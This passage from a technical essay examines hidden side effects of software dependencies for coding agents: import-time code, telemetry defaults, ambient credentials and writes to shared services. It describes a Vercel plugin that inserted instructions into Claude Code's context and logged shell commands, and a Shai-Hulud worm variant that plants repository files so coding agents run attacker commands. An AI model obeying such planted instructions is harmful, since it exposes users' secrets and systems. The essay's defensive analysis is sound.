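| Dynamic loading | 15 | 13 |
| Other | 8 | 0 |

With dynamic loading, a program chooses at runtime which module to load. In all 15 of these cases, it did so by searching for plugins. Thirteen of the 15 used files, the network or similar capabilities, compared with 20 of the 1,324 cases that began in ordinary modules and packages. Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is large and fits how plugins work, since they run inside the host program with all of its access.

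The problems described in security advisories are much more serious. Chen and Li found 31 import-related vulnerabilities, 20 of which took effect during initialisation. Of those 20, 18 were rated High or Critical in severity, and 14 allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code. Several advisories described the same flaw, so the 20 vulnerabilities had 14 root causes in 10 packages.

Eight of the 20 involved generated Python, meaning code that a conventional tool writes from some other description. For example, datamodel-code-generator reads a description of a data format and writes matching Python classes. Before a fix in 2026, an attacker who controlled the description could insert a statement into one of the class bodies, and it would run only when someone imported the generated file. An agent that downloaded such a description, generated the classes and imported them would have carried out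 the attack through routine steps, without any malicious package.

Chen and Li also tested how reliably existing code checkers identify these bugs. Pylint, a widely used checker, detected the circular import in all 30 small test programs they built from real cases, but in only 14 of the 30 original packages. Its warning disappeared in only nine of the test programs after they were repaired. Many repairs keep the circular import and only change when the modules need each other, so a checker that only follows which module imports which can't detect the repair. Such a checker also doesn't cover what the modules do to files or the network.

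### How often harmless libraries act on import

ImportMine counts only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. It leaves out a library that contacts its maker's server on import if everyone involved considers that normal. Even among bugs, a crash is far more likely to be noticed than a quietly opened connection. We therefore can't use the 33 cases out of 1,347 to estimate what share of healthy libraries use the network on import. The closest evidence in the study is 17 bugs that it attributes to a side effect happening too early, which developers most often fixed by removing the side effect.

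*Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025) labelled the harmful statements in 370 malicious PyPI packages, chosen at random from a collection of 9,536. It found 25 instances of code set to run on import, compared with 155 in the top level of a setup file and 111 that replaced a standard installation step. Attackers in this sample clearly preferred to run code during installation, though code that runs on import may be harder to catch.

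Measuring how non-malicious libraries behave would take dynamic analysis, which means running each package in a sandbox and recording what it does. The Open Source Security Foundation's Package Analysis project does this for newly published packages, recording the files they touch, the commands they run and the addresses they contact. Ryan and colleagues mention another collection of such recordings, QUT-DV25. Both were set up to study malicious software, and nobody seems to have published a simpler count of how many of the thousand most popular Python libraries contact a server when a program imports them and does nothing else. The experiment seems easy to run. A researcher could install each library in a clean sandbox, import it in a new process and log the connections, then repeat the test with common plugins present, since these can change the result.

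It is reasonable to believe that importing some libraries causes network traffic, since some telemetry works this way, but without that count there is no basis for giving a percentage.

### Lazy imports

Python 3.15 also lets a program postpone an import. Galindo Salgado and colleagues proposed the change in October 2025, and the Steering Council accepted it a month later. If a programmer writes `lazy import json`, Python creates a placeholder and loads the module only when the program first uses the name `json`. Ordinary imports still load immediately, so existing programs behave as before.

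The purpose is speed. According to the proposal, command-line tools can start 50–70% faster because they no longer load modules that a given run doesn't need. Developers had already been postponing imports by hand for years. About 17% of the imports in Python's standard library, excluding tests, are inside functions so that they run later, and 165 of the repairs in ImportMine postponed an import.

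According to the proposal, lazy imports "only change when something happens, not what happens". The one exception is when the program never uses the imported name, so the module never loads and its hidden side effects never occur. The review classifier uses all five names it imports, so making both of its import lines lazy would only move the effects a few lines down.

Laziness also applies only to the import line that requests it, so when a lazily imported module loads, its own ordinary imports run immediately. Starting Python with `-X lazy_imports=all` makes most imports in a program lazy, but it does not affect `.pth` lines, imports inside `try` blocks, or calls that load a module by a name chosen at runtime.

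Lazy imports may make the effects harder for a reviewer to locate, because they occur where the program first uses the imported name rather than at a known line near the top of the file, as with an ordinary import. That first use may be inside a function that runs only under certain conditions. A test that only imports the program's modules will miss the effects.

Some libraries need their import-time effects, for example to add a plugin to the host program's list. Python therefore lets an application name modules that must always load immediately. The proposal's example filter exempts two modules, one of which is called `metrics_collector`.

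Postponing an import can also change which code runs. Python searches for a lazily imported module when it is first used, so a package installed after the import line runs but before that first use may be loaded in its place. Galindo Salgado and colleagues advise tools that install packages to load everything they need before installing anything. An agent could run into the same problem in a notebook, where one Python process stays open for hours and the agent may install a new package during that time.

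## Telemetry sent by libraries and developer tools

Some libraries send telemetry to their makers when a program imports them or first calls them. According to *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects* (Cox, 2023), developers collect it to learn which parts of their software people use and whether those parts work as expected.

### What counts as telemetry

Programmers also use "telemetry" for monitoring that users set up themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, Claude Code users can have the tool send metrics and logs to a server they choose, so this monitoring isn't hidden from them. The usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic is telemetry in the sense used here.

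Telemetry can overlap with licence checks, which verify whether the user has the right to use the software. MUI says that MUI X, its set of components for web interfaces, collects usage data to improve the library and to support licence compliance.

An update check requests the latest version number from a server. Gradio is a library for building web interfaces to machine-learning models. In a 2024 copy of its source code on Hugging Face's site, one function looks up the latest version and prints a message if the user's copy is old, and separate functions report usage. An update check is for the user's benefit, but it still shows the server's operator the machine's network address and roughly when the program ran.

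Like telemetry, the malicious litellm releases gathered data and sent it out without the user requesting it. Telemetry differs from data theft in what is sent, whether the maker has disclosed it, and whether the user can refuse. A log of network connections doesn't show any of these differences.

### How a report leaves the machine

The following invented charting library reports each import to its maker:

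```python
# charts/__init__.py
import os, queue, threading

events = queue.Queue()

def record(name):
    if os.getenv("CHARTS_NO_TELEMETRY"):     # the user has opted out
        return
    events.put({"event": name, "version": "2.1"})

def worker():
    while True:
        event = events.get()                 # waits for the next event
        try:
            send(event)                      # makes one small web request
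        except Exception:
            pass                             # discards any error

threading.Thread(target=worker, daemon=True).start()
record("import")                             # runs on import
```

The last line puts a small record in a queue and returns without waiting for it to be sent. A background thread sends the record. If the network is down, the thread discards the error, so the user never sees it.

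Hugging Face's libraries work in much the same way. The genetics project GeneNetwork has a copy of the telemetry code in its public repository. To report an event, a library calls a shared function with a topic, such as `transformers/examples`. The function does nothing if the user has turned telemetry off or put the libraries in offline mode. Otherwise it queues the event for a background thread, which sends a web request with the topic in the address, details of the library and other installed packages in the header, and an empty body. The request doesn't include the user's login token. If the request fails, the thread writes a line to the debug log, which users don't normally see.

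Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists both packages in the review classifier, `transformers` and `datasets`, among the libraries that collect some data by default, each with its own policy on what to collect. A reviewer can't tell from the classifier's twelve lines whether the packages send telemetry. A list of the servers the program contacted wouldn't show this either, because telemetry goes to the same Hugging Face service that supplies the model.

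A single test run can also miss the telemetry, because Python stops this kind of background thread when the main program ends, and a very short script may finish before sending its report.

### Six documented cases

Six tools can be compared using their makers' documentation, and all of them send telemetry by default. CocoIndex is a library that prepares data for AI applications (CocoIndex, *Anonymous usage telemetry*). Prefect runs and schedules data-processing jobs. Graphiti stores an AI agent's memory as a graph (Zep, *Telemetry*). AppKit is a kit for building web apps on Databricks' platform (Databricks, *Privacy*). AWS Transform is a service for modernising old software (AWS, *Usage Telemetry*). MLflow is a widely used tool for recording machine-learning experiments, and MLflow's *Usage Tracking* describes its telemetry in detail.

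Users can turn off telemetry in most of these libraries and tools with an environment variable, a named setting that a program normally inherits from whatever started it.

| Tool | When it sends | What it reports, besides versions and platform | How to turn it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CocoIndex | On import, and when a program creates, updates or drops an app | The event's name, and a tag if the user has set one | Environment variable |
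| Prefect | At milestones such as the first job, once per installation; its server sends every ten minutes | The milestone | Environment variable or command; off on build servers it detects |
| Zep's Graphiti | When a program initialises Graphiti | A stored random ID, and which model and database providers the program uses | Environment variable; off during tests with pytest |
| Databricks AppKit | At startup, then every five minutes; request figures every minute | The app's client ID, and the number, speed and errors of requests | Environment variable |
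| AWS Transform | While it transforms code | The names of the editor and the agent, and whether the work is local or remote | Telling the agent, in every session |
| MLflow | At any of 36 kinds of event | Random IDs, and each event's duration, result and some settings | Environment variable; off on many build servers |

A script that contains only `import cocoindex` sends a telemetry event to a service called Scarf. The event contains only the event name, the platform and the Python version. CocoIndex sends no identifier for the machine or the user, but Scarf uses the network address to estimate a rough location and then discards the address. Only release builds include the telemetry, so a developer who compiled a development version from source and watched its traffic would see no events.

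Identifiers let a library's maker learn much more from its telemetry. Graphiti stores a random ID in the user's home folder, so Zep could tell that forty runs came from one user, though not who that user is. AppKit's reports include the ID the app uses to log in to Databricks. Databricks could presumably look up which customer an ID belongs to, although it calls the data anonymised. AppKit also keeps reporting for as long as the app runs, so an app that an agent starts for a test and leaves running sends 288 heartbeats a day.

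AWS Transform reports details about the agent, for instance that Claude Code is running in VS Code, and AWS uses this to decide which combinations to test. Users opt out by telling the agent in the chat that they don't want telemetry, and they have to repeat this in every new session. This opt-out works only if a language model follows the instruction, whereas software that checks an environment variable doesn't depend on the model.

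What a tool collects can grow from one version to the next. An older edition of MLflow's *Usage Tracking* lists ten kinds of event, while the current one lists 36, and version 3.7.0 added a random ID for each installation. Eleven of the 26 additions concern MLflow's gateway to outside models, and MLflow still doesn't collect the contents of models or code. But someone who read and accepted the old list hasn't accepted these additions. An agent that installs `mlflow` on a fresh machine without specifying a version gets the latest release and whatever data collection comes with it.

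Gradio's *Environment Variables* lists a setting that controls analytics and defaults to `"True"`, but the description breaks off mid-sentence: "Whether Gradio should provide". According to the 2024 source code, when a program launched an app, that version of Gradio reported the names of the interface's components, including custom ones, and whether the app required a login. It also looked up the machine's public IP address through an Amazon service and added it to the report.

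These cases can't show how common telemetry is, because most come from makers who document it. Ecosyste.ms hosts a catalogue of tools that send telemetry, with instructions for turning it off, but it isn't a representative sample either. Cox, a well-placed developer, had the impression in 2023 that the vast majority of open-source projects avoided telemetry, but he didn't base this on a count, so we can't give a reliable percentage.

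The agent's harness may also send telemetry. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, the network-security company Chaser Systems recorded the traffic of seven coding agents between July and September 2025, while each added a leaderboard to a small game. With default settings, Claude Code made almost a thousand telemetry requests, totaling 2.4 MB. Codex sent little more than a session ID and a version number. Gemini CLI made eight requests, then over a hundred more when the tester blocked the receiving server. Those versions are long out of date, so the figures are mainly useful for scale. A library that sends one event on import adds very little to traffic like Claude Code's.

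### The makers' case and the Go debate

Developers want telemetry because users report only some of the problems they run into. Cox, who led work on the programming language Go at Google, gives an example. In early 2020, the Go team changed how it packaged Go for Macs, and after that even a basic web server wouldn't compile unless the user had installed Xcode, Apple's developer tools. Users apparently thought this was normal, and nobody reported it for three years. A count of how often Go failed to find its prebuilt files would have exposed the fault, because on the affected Macs it failed every time.

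Telemetry can reveal how people use a tool even when it collects very little data. Greenman, Jeffrey and colleagues (2024) studied how people use Luau, the programming language of the games platform Roblox. They sampled 1% of sessions and collected error counts, but no source code, file names or error messages. From these records, they found that sessions without optional type checking, which catches certain mistakes before a program runs, outnumbered those with it by about a hundred to one.

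In February 2023 Cox proposed that Go's own tools, such as its compiler, should send telemetry by default, though programs built with Go would not. *The Design of Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023) describes machines that keep weekly counts on their own disks and occasionally upload some of them, without any identifier. The Go team would publish the data and its reasons for collecting each count.

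The design relies on sampling. At 99% confidence, a percentage estimated from *n* random reports has a margin of error of at most about 1.29/√*n*. Around 16,000 reports a week give a margin of one percentage point, however many installations exist. If a million machines take part, each needs to report in only 1.6% of weeks, which is less than once a year.

*Go and telemetry* (Cox, 2023) invited comments from Go's developers, and Jan Mercl replied the same day that opt-out telemetry was "a non-starter". In a longer GitHub discussion, *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, one commenter accepted that the data would be invaluable and the technical design sound, but argued that only an opt-in system would provide informed consent.

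Just over two weeks later, *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023) changed the default to off. Several people had told Cox that they would gladly turn this system on but would turn it off if it were on by default. He also worried that less careful projects would cite Go as a precedent. With fewer participants, each machine has to report more often. If 100,000 take part instead of a million, each has to report in 16% of weeks, or about once every six weeks.

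Participation was low at first. Findley (2024), in *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*, reports that about 100 users opted in after the first release. After the team began prompting some users of the VS Code editor, the number rose to about 1,800 a week. By the formula above, 1,800 reports give a margin of about three percentage points, which is enough for many decisions. Bias is the larger problem, because the prompt made VS Code users overrepresented, and a bigger sample of the same kind wouldn't correct that. Even so, the data led to fixes for many bugs that users had never reported. The system is still running, and Go has published charts for the second week of November 2026. Some of the counters have names such as `gopls/mcp-tool`. MCP is a protocol that lets language models call outside tools, so the team now seems to measure use by AI agents as well.

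The MLflow project defends collecting telemetry by default, arguing that an opt-in system would get data only from a small, self-selected group. Go's opt-in telemetry has drawn only such a group, but the data has still been useful.

Go's telemetry rules suit agents well, although Cox wrote them before coding agents were common. Go keeps the data on the user's machine unless someone opts in to uploading it. In the original design, a machine also waited at least a week before its first upload, and Cox accepted that short-lived build containers would never appear in the data. An agent's disposable sandbox wouldn't either. Greenman and colleagues mention that Roblox has a stricter rule for its open-source Luau tools, which send no telemetry because people use them on build servers and expect the same result every time.

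### Whether the user has agreed

Makers who switch telemetry on by default usually defend it by saying that they disclose it and that anyone can turn it off. Agents seem to weaken this defence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Telemetry that is on by default is fair only if someone sees a notice and can refuse.
2. When an agent installs and runs a package, the notice may never reach a person.
3. So the user has not agreed.

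The opening premise is open to two objections. Mercl and others in the Go debate hold that only an explicit yes counts as agreement, so a notice wasn't enough even before agents came along. Someone else might say that CocoIndex's three fields need nobody's agreement, just as a website doesn't need permission to count its visitors. That is plausible for a platform name and a version number but much less so for file names or commands, so how much notice a maker owes depends on what the software sends.

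Libraries often show no telemetry notice that an agent could hide. The documentation for CocoIndex, Graphiti and AppKit explains how to turn telemetry off but doesn't mention an on-screen message. Even a person who typed `import cocoindex` themselves would learn about the telemetry only from the website. When an agent chooses the library, though, the user loses one chance to find out, because people who choose a library themselves often look at its documentation first.

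Under Prefect's documented rules, code run by an agent can send telemetry without showing the notice a person would see. Prefect prints a brief notice the first time someone imports it in an interactive terminal, where a person types commands and reads the output. It sends no telemetry from a build server, a machine that builds and tests software automatically, which it recognises by environment variables such as `CI`. An agent's shell may fit neither description, because the harness captures the output instead of showing it in a terminal and may not have set any of those variables.

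Prefect sends its "first import" event only from interactive terminals, so the agent's import would send nothing. But when the agent's program defined and ran its first job, Prefect would report both milestones. If the user later opened Prefect in a terminal, the notice would appear after the data had already been sent. Prefect also records past milestones on the local disk, so an agent that gets a fresh container for every task would send "first" events repeatedly. This would be bad for Prefect too, because one busy agent would look like many new users. Prefect could avoid both problems by sending milestones only where it can also show the notice.

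How often agents work in such a shell depends on the harness. In one Claude Code event that Chaser Systems captured, the field for whether the tool is running on a build server was false. Commands normally inherit the harness's environment, so Prefect would probably not have detected a build server in that session. But a harness can add its own environment variables, which users can check by asking the agent to print them.

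Sometimes a telemetry notice does appear in the output and the agent reads it. Whether that counts as telling the user depends on what the user has delegated. Most people would say a company had its chance to refuse if a contractor it hired to set up its servers ignored such a notice, but a contractor has some idea of what the client would mind and can ask. A user who asked for a chart has told the agent nothing about telemetry. With a standing instruction to refuse telemetry, the user would have actually delegated the decision, and the agent could often follow the instruction easily. For example, a single line of Python above the import can turn off Graphiti's telemetry.

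The conclusion is therefore usually true, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with agents. Few people who typed the same commands themselves would have meaningfully agreed to the telemetry either. Agents create a new problem mainly where software, such as Prefect, relies on signs that a person is present.

Users can opt out in advance, but no single setting covers every tool. The environment variable `DO_NOT_TRACK` works for MLflow and AppKit, and Apache Sedona's *Telemetry* documents it for Sedona, a geographic data library, as well. CocoIndex and Graphiti document only their own variables. MLflow's documentation also warns that a program started with an empty environment loses the setting. A user who has opted out in their own terminal may therefore not be opted out in the agent's sandbox.

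### The Vercel plugin dispute

Telemetry is riskier when it includes free text. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, offers a plugin that gives coding agents knowledge of its products. According to Vercel's announcement, the plugin observes file edits and terminal commands so that it can add relevant information to the model's context. In April 2026 the developer Akshay Chugh was working on a project unrelated to Vercel when Claude Code asked for permission to share the text of prompts.

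According to TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'*, Chugh read the plugin's source code to find out why. The plugin had inserted instructions into the model's context to ask the question and then run shell commands depending on the answer. Nothing on the screen distinguished the plugin's question from Claude Code's own.

The question covered only prompts. In every project, the plugin also sent, by default, details of the machine at the start of each session and the full text of the shell commands Claude Code ran. The plugin already had code that detected which framework a project used, but didn't use it to limit the collection. Users could turn the telemetry off with an environment variable, which Vercel documented in the plugin's folder but didn't mention during installation.

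An engineer who had worked on the plugin, posting as andrewqu, replied on Hacker News that it was active everywhere because Vercel also wanted to help with new projects that didn't yet use its services. The engineer said the data was anonymous because it carried only a random ID, and that the plugin collected prompts only from users who agreed. According to the engineer, Claude Code's plugin system offered no better way to ask them, and the team couldn't improve the plugin without any data.

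The claim of anonymity is the weakest part of this reply, because a shell command can contain a password, a customer's name or the address of a private server, and a random ID doesn't remove them. One commenter planned to tell colleagues to treat every secret on a machine that had used the plugin as compromised. Another had checked that the plugin logged commands word for word. They thought this almost certainly broke the EU's data-protection law and were writing to the authorities.

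Other telemetry avoids the problem by leaving out free text. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, omits error messages because they can contain credentials. Vercel is more careful with its command-line tool. Vercel's *Telemetry* says the tool does not collect file paths or environment variables, although it attaches the user's account, team and project IDs to each event.

The point about Claude Code is fairer. Chugh agreed that the harness was partly at fault, and was angrier with Anthropic, for letting plugins see prompts at all, than with Vercel. But a limited plugin system explains only why the question looked the way it did, not why the plugin sent commands without asking.

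In this case, the agent passed the question on to the user, who could refuse. But the question left out the rest, so the user hadn't agreed to it. One commenter on Hacker News defended Vercel for at least asking, then withdrew the defence after learning that the question didn't cover commands.

Chugh asked Vercel to make the basic telemetry opt-in, describe it in plain language and limit it to Vercel projects. In the thread, andrewqu promised clearer wording but didn't offer to change the default.

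## Libraries that write to shared services

Besides sending telemetry to the company that makes it, a library can write to systems that belong to the user's team, such as a database, a storage bucket (a named container for files in a cloud service) or an experiment tracker, which records the settings and results of training runs. The agent's code may not mention any of these systems. These writes can do more damage than a usage report because colleagues rely on the data in them.

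### What a library needs in order to write

A write to a shared service succeeds only if some code attempts it and has both a destination and permission. That code is usually deep inside a package. It can take the destination from an environment variable, a configuration file, an account setting or a default built into the library. Permission normally comes from a key or login.

Even a program that states its purpose openly may leave some of this out. An agent might save its results with this script:

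```python
import boto3

s3 = boto3.client("s3")
s3.upload_file("scores.csv", "team-results", "scores.csv")
```

The library `boto3` lets Python programs control Amazon's cloud services. The upload is visible in the script, whose last line names both the file and the bucket. But the script contains no credentials, so `boto3` has to look for them. According to AWS, it checks eleven possible sources in order and stops at the first credentials it finds. The list starts with values passed in the code, continues with environment variables and several configuration files, and ends with a service that gives temporary credentials to programs on Amazon's own machines.

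Credentials that any code in a process can find this way are called ambient. Environment variables are the simplest case. A key the user exports in a terminal normally reaches the harness started from that terminal, then the Python process the harness starts, and then every package in that process. Cloud machines work similarly. AWS, for example, makes a machine's temporary credentials available to the code running on it, including the program's dependencies.

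Other cloud companies offer similar chains for finding credentials. Google Cloud checks an environment variable, then a file created by its login command, then the account attached to the machine. Microsoft's preconfigured chain, `DefaultAzureCredential`, also begins with environment variables.

These chains make developers less likely to leave a key in code where others could find it, because they don't have to supply one there. Google Cloud also points out that the same code can run in development or in production without changing how it logs in. The drawback is that a reviewer can't tell from the code which of the two it will affect. If a user has exported production keys for a deployment, `boto3` uses them ahead of a personal login stored in a file. An agent started from that terminal could then change production with a script that used the personal account the day before.

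Sometimes a library needs no key to write to a shared service. For example, a company may run a tracking server that accepts data from any machine on its internal network.

### Integrations that switch on when a package is installed

Some libraries connect to other software as soon as they detect it. This resembles plugin discovery, except that the library already contains the connecting code and only checks whether the other package is present.

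The `Trainer` in the review classifier used to do this. Its `report_to` setting controls where it sends training records, and in version 4 of `transformers` the default was `"all"`. The version 4 edition of Hugging Face's *Callbacks* lists eleven tools that `Trainer` would use if it found them, including the trackers Weights & Biases, Comet and MLflow. In an early copy of the source code on Hugging Face's site, the code gave a warning and left Comet off if the Comet key was missing. For Weights & Biases, it checked only that the package was present and that no setting had disabled the tracker.

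Version 5, released in January 2026, changed the default to `"none"`. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* list this as a breaking change and explain that users now have to name the trackers they want. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* for version 5.8.1 gives the same default.

The Kubeflow integration in version 5 still switches on automatically. Kubeflow runs training jobs on a cluster of machines. If a job runs there with a particular feature enabled, `Trainer` reports its progress, the estimated time remaining and measures such as the error rate, up to once every five seconds. Kubeflow sets environment variables that give the address of the server receiving the reports and the location of a login token. Whoever runs the cluster has arguably asked for these reports, but the training program contains no reference to them.

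Installing a package can also affect which credentials a program finds. One of AWS's Python toolkits keeps the code for some credential sources in separate packages, so where it can look depends partly on which other packages are installed.

### The classifier and the team's workspace

The review classifier can publish its training run even though none of its twelve lines contains an instruction to do so. Suppose the user's team tracks its experiments with Weights & Biases. An earlier project installed the tracker's package, `wandb`, in the Python environment where the agent works, which also contains a late release of `transformers` 4. The user's key is in the environment variable `WANDB_API_KEY`.

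The agent runs its install command. The command doesn't specify a version, so `pip` keeps the version of `transformers` that is already installed. When the program calls `trainer.train()`, `Trainer` detects `wandb`, which finds the key and starts a new run.

Two defaults determine the destination. The project is called `huggingface` unless an environment variable gives another name. The account's settings determine whether that project belongs to the user or to a team, which Weights & Biases describes as a collaborative workspace. Those settings can therefore determine whether colleagues see the agent's run. On the company's forum, a user called xtom reported that after they created a team, scripts run with only the key exported uploaded to the team's project. Someone replied that xtom could name the destination in the code or change the default location on the settings page.

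By default, Weights & Biases saves the model's settings, its results over time, measurements of the machine, and the program's terminal output. The terminal output is probably the most sensitive. The classifier prints only a score, but an agent trying to improve it might print some misclassified reviews after training, and Weights & Biases would then store customers' words. Projects are private by default, so this wouldn't normally make the text public. The trained model stays on the machine unless another environment variable, `WANDB_LOG_MODEL`, is set to upload it. An earlier project may have set that too.

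Weights & Biases prints a link to the run, which the agent can read and pass on, but by then the run exists. Without a key, the user would probably have noticed sooner. In *SFTTrainer is using wandb.ai*, adimaunahan noticed the integration because of a missing login, asked how to train with a related Hugging Face tool without a Weights & Biases account, and solved the problem with `report_to="none"`.

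On a fresh machine in December 2026, the agent's command would install version 5, and the same twelve lines would publish nothing to Weights & Biases. But version 4 remains in existing environments and lockfiles. To predict what the program will do, a reviewer needs to know the version of `transformers`, the other installed packages, the environment variables and the settings of an online account.

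The new default seems better for agents, because an agent can easily add `report_to="wandb"` if the project's instructions ask for it, and an unwanted upload can't be fully undone once colleagues have read the customer text in it. The old default could help people who forget to record experiments, and Weights & Biases advertises that its integration needs no code changes. A team may have put a key in a shared environment so that every run would be tracked, including an agent's. Under version 5, that team loses the record unless the agent adds the argument, as Weights & Biases now shows in its guide.

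### Buckets, schemas, error reports and traces

SageMaker is Amazon's service for training and running models. According to Amazon's *Source code for sagemaker.core.helper.session_helper*, SageMaker's Python library creates a storage bucket if a program needs one and hasn't named it. The bucket's name combines the word `sagemaker`, the region and the account number. Calling `session.upload_data("reviews.csv")` can therefore create a new bucket in the company's account, even though the programmer only specified an upload.

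Naming a bucket doesn't always prevent this. A developer who posted the question *How to specify S3 bucket training debug output* on Hugging Face's forum had given SageMaker a bucket name. Predictions and saved models went to that bucket, but a default bucket also appeared, with folders for debugging output, performance measurements and source code. The posted program stores the chosen bucket name in a session object but never passes that session to the object that starts the training job. The training object presumably created a second session with the default settings, which would explain the default bucket.

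Object-relational mappers let a program treat database rows as ordinary objects, and some can also change the schema, which is the structure of the tables. If a project turns on the `synchronize` setting in TypeORM, a mapper for JavaScript and TypeScript, TypeORM compares the program's classes with the tables at every start and changes the tables to match. The setting is off by default, and TypeORM's documentation warns against using it in production because it can destroy data.

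An agent working on such a project might rename a class field from `phone` to `mobile` and start the program to check that it still works. TypeORM would then delete the `phone` column, including its data, and add an empty `mobile` column. If the project is configured to use a database the whole team shares, everyone loses the phone numbers.

Sentry collects error reports from running software. Its Python library can read the destination from an environment variable, `SENTRY_DSN`, and sends nothing if it has no destination. If it has one, it sends all errors by default, with the surrounding lines of source code and the values of local variables, according to Sentry's *Options for Python*. It labels them `production` unless the project sets another label. The library also connects automatically to packages it detects, such as Flask, a library for building websites.

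These defaults suit a live website, but they can cause problems when an agent runs tests. Suppose a Flask project starts Sentry whenever it loads, and the agent's environment contains the Sentry address that the live site uses. If the agent runs a test that makes a request fail on purpose, Sentry sends the failure to the team's error tracker, labelled as a production error. A colleague may then investigate a fault that no customer experienced. If the agent copied a real customer's record to reproduce a bug, the report may contain that too, although Sentry can filter out values with names such as `password`.

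Sentry also connects automatically to OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building AI agents. The SDK does its own tracing, which records the steps an agent takes and sends them to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK*, the library looks for the environment variable `OPENAI_API_KEY` as soon as a program imports it, and uses that key both to call a language model and for tracing, which is on by default. A user who sets the key only to call a model therefore also enables the library to upload traces. Tracing is also on by default in the JavaScript version. Developers can turn tracing off or give it a separate key.

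### The Shai-Hulud worms

Attackers have built malware that uses ambient credentials to spread from one developer to the next. *The Developer Is the New Perimeter* (Trent, 2026) dates the first of these worms, Shai-Hulud, to September 2025. A malicious package typically runs an install script that collects the keys on the machine, including those for npm and GitHub. If it finds an npm key, it publishes infected versions of other packages the victim maintains, which can then infect anyone who installs them. If it finds a GitHub key, it often creates a public repository in the victim's account and puts the stolen data there.

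The worm can find packages and repositories that the victim's code never names, because anyone who holds a key can look up what the account controls. The registry receives what looks like an ordinary release from the usual maintainer. GitHub describes the same general pattern, in which attackers use stolen credentials to spread the malware and keep them to exploit later.

Trent reports that between late April and mid-May 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 npm packages and several on PyPI, with about 400 malicious versions. The group behind it, TeamPCP, published the worm's source code on 12 May, and others soon made copies. Australian police arrested two alleged members in late August, but attacks continued.

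On 8 October a variant appeared in the npm package of Tensorlake, which provides sandboxes for AI agents. Automated scanners flagged it within minutes. It often did nothing on build servers but acted on developers' computers, where many coding agents also run. It stole the configuration files of AI coding tools along with other secrets. With a GitHub key, it could also alter the victim's repositories by adding files that make Claude Code or VS Code run commands. An agent that later opened such a repository might run the attacker's code without installing any package.

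Provenance, a signed record of which build system produced a package, didn't stop these attacks. In a wave on 11 May, attackers got into the build process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and took a short-lived key from the build machine's memory. The malicious packages had valid provenance because TanStack's real build system had produced them. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten more malicious versions in August, all with valid provenance. Valid provenance shows where a package was built, but not that its maintainers meant to release it. Since May 2026, npm has let maintainers require a person's approval for each release.

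The worms and the tracker example have the same technical components but use credentials differently. `wandb` reads the key for its own service and uploads to that key's account, whereas a worm gathers every key it can find and uses each one for whatever access it grants.

### Documented writes and keys set for another purpose

The makers of the legitimate tools above document the behaviour. One might therefore object that nothing is hidden, since users ought to know what their libraries do. A data scientist who used `Trainer` every day in 2025 would probably have expected the run to appear in Weights & Biases.

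Documented telemetry counts as hidden, and so does this write, because documentation can describe what a library does under given conditions but not which conditions hold on a particular machine. Hugging Face could document that `Trainer` would use any tracker it found, but it couldn't know that this user had `wandb` installed, a key in the environment and a team workspace as the default.

Documentation can also be out of date. In May 2026, four months after the default changed to `"none"`, the Chinese translation of Hugging Face's *Callbacks* still listed it as `"all"`. A reviewer who relied on that page would have expected a write that did not happen.

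A write can match the purpose of a key and still be unauthorised. A maintainer creates an npm key to publish packages, and the worm uses it to publish packages, but the maintainer never agreed to that. A rule that judged writes by the key's purpose would therefore allow the worm's writes but reject OpenAI's tracing for a user who only wanted to call a model. The effect of the tracing is fairly mild, since OpenAI already receives the text of those calls.

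A better test is whether someone entitled to decide chose this kind of write. A team that puts a tracker key in a shared environment so that every run is recorded has chosen it, so the write from an agent's run there is hidden but authorised. xtom had chosen to record runs but not to send them to the team. Many cases with agents will be less clear, because the user exported the key before using an agent and never considered whether the agent's trial runs should be recorded, and the key doesn't show what the user intended.

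### The confused deputy and object capabilities

Computer scientists call a program that uses its authority for the wrong purpose a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

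The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it had authority from one party, took instructions from another, and had no information about which authority went with which instruction.

Amazon's default bucket once posed a similar risk. Anyone who knows a company's account number can work out the name of its default bucket, so an outsider could create a bucket with that name first. The company's program would then use the company's credentials to upload data to the outsider's bucket. Amazon's library now attaches the expected owner's account number to many of its requests for the default bucket, so an upload fails if someone else owns it. The library doesn't do this for other buckets, because some programs have good reason to write to another account.

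The tracker is a weaker example of a confused deputy because nobody misled `Trainer`, and it had the same privileges as the program that called it. A coding agent can be a clearer example. A stranger who writes installation instructions for a public project has no access to the user's accounts, but if the agent follows those instructions and installs a harmful package, the package's code runs with the user's access.

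One remedy is to make the deputy check on whose behalf it is acting, as Amazon's library does when it verifies the bucket's owner. The object-capability approach tries to remove the need for such checks. It allows code to act only on objects that other code has handed to it, so naming a resource and having permission to use it are no longer separate. An invented version of the classifier might look like this:

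```python
workspace = connect("reviews-team", key)     # the only line that uses the key
trainer = Trainer(model=model, args=args, tracker=workspace)
```

`Trainer` would be unable to reach a tracker unless the program passed it a `tracker` object. A reviewer could find every possible write to a shared service by following the objects the program passes. In version 5 of `transformers`, the code now has to name the tracker, as in `report_to="wandb"`, but the key and the workspace still come from the environment and the account.

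Programmers would have to pass such objects through many layers of code, and credential chains became popular partly because they avoid that work. An agent can do the extra typing easily. A more serious problem is that Python doesn't enforce the rule. Any package can read the environment variables and the files in the user's home folder, so the rule would only restrain libraries written to follow it. Stopping a worm requires keeping the keys out of the process altogether. Libraries that follow the rule would also have to give up convenient defaults. The developer on Hugging Face's forum created a session with the right bucket, but when the program failed to pass it on, the library apparently created another session instead of stopping with an error.

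## How coding agents choose and install packages

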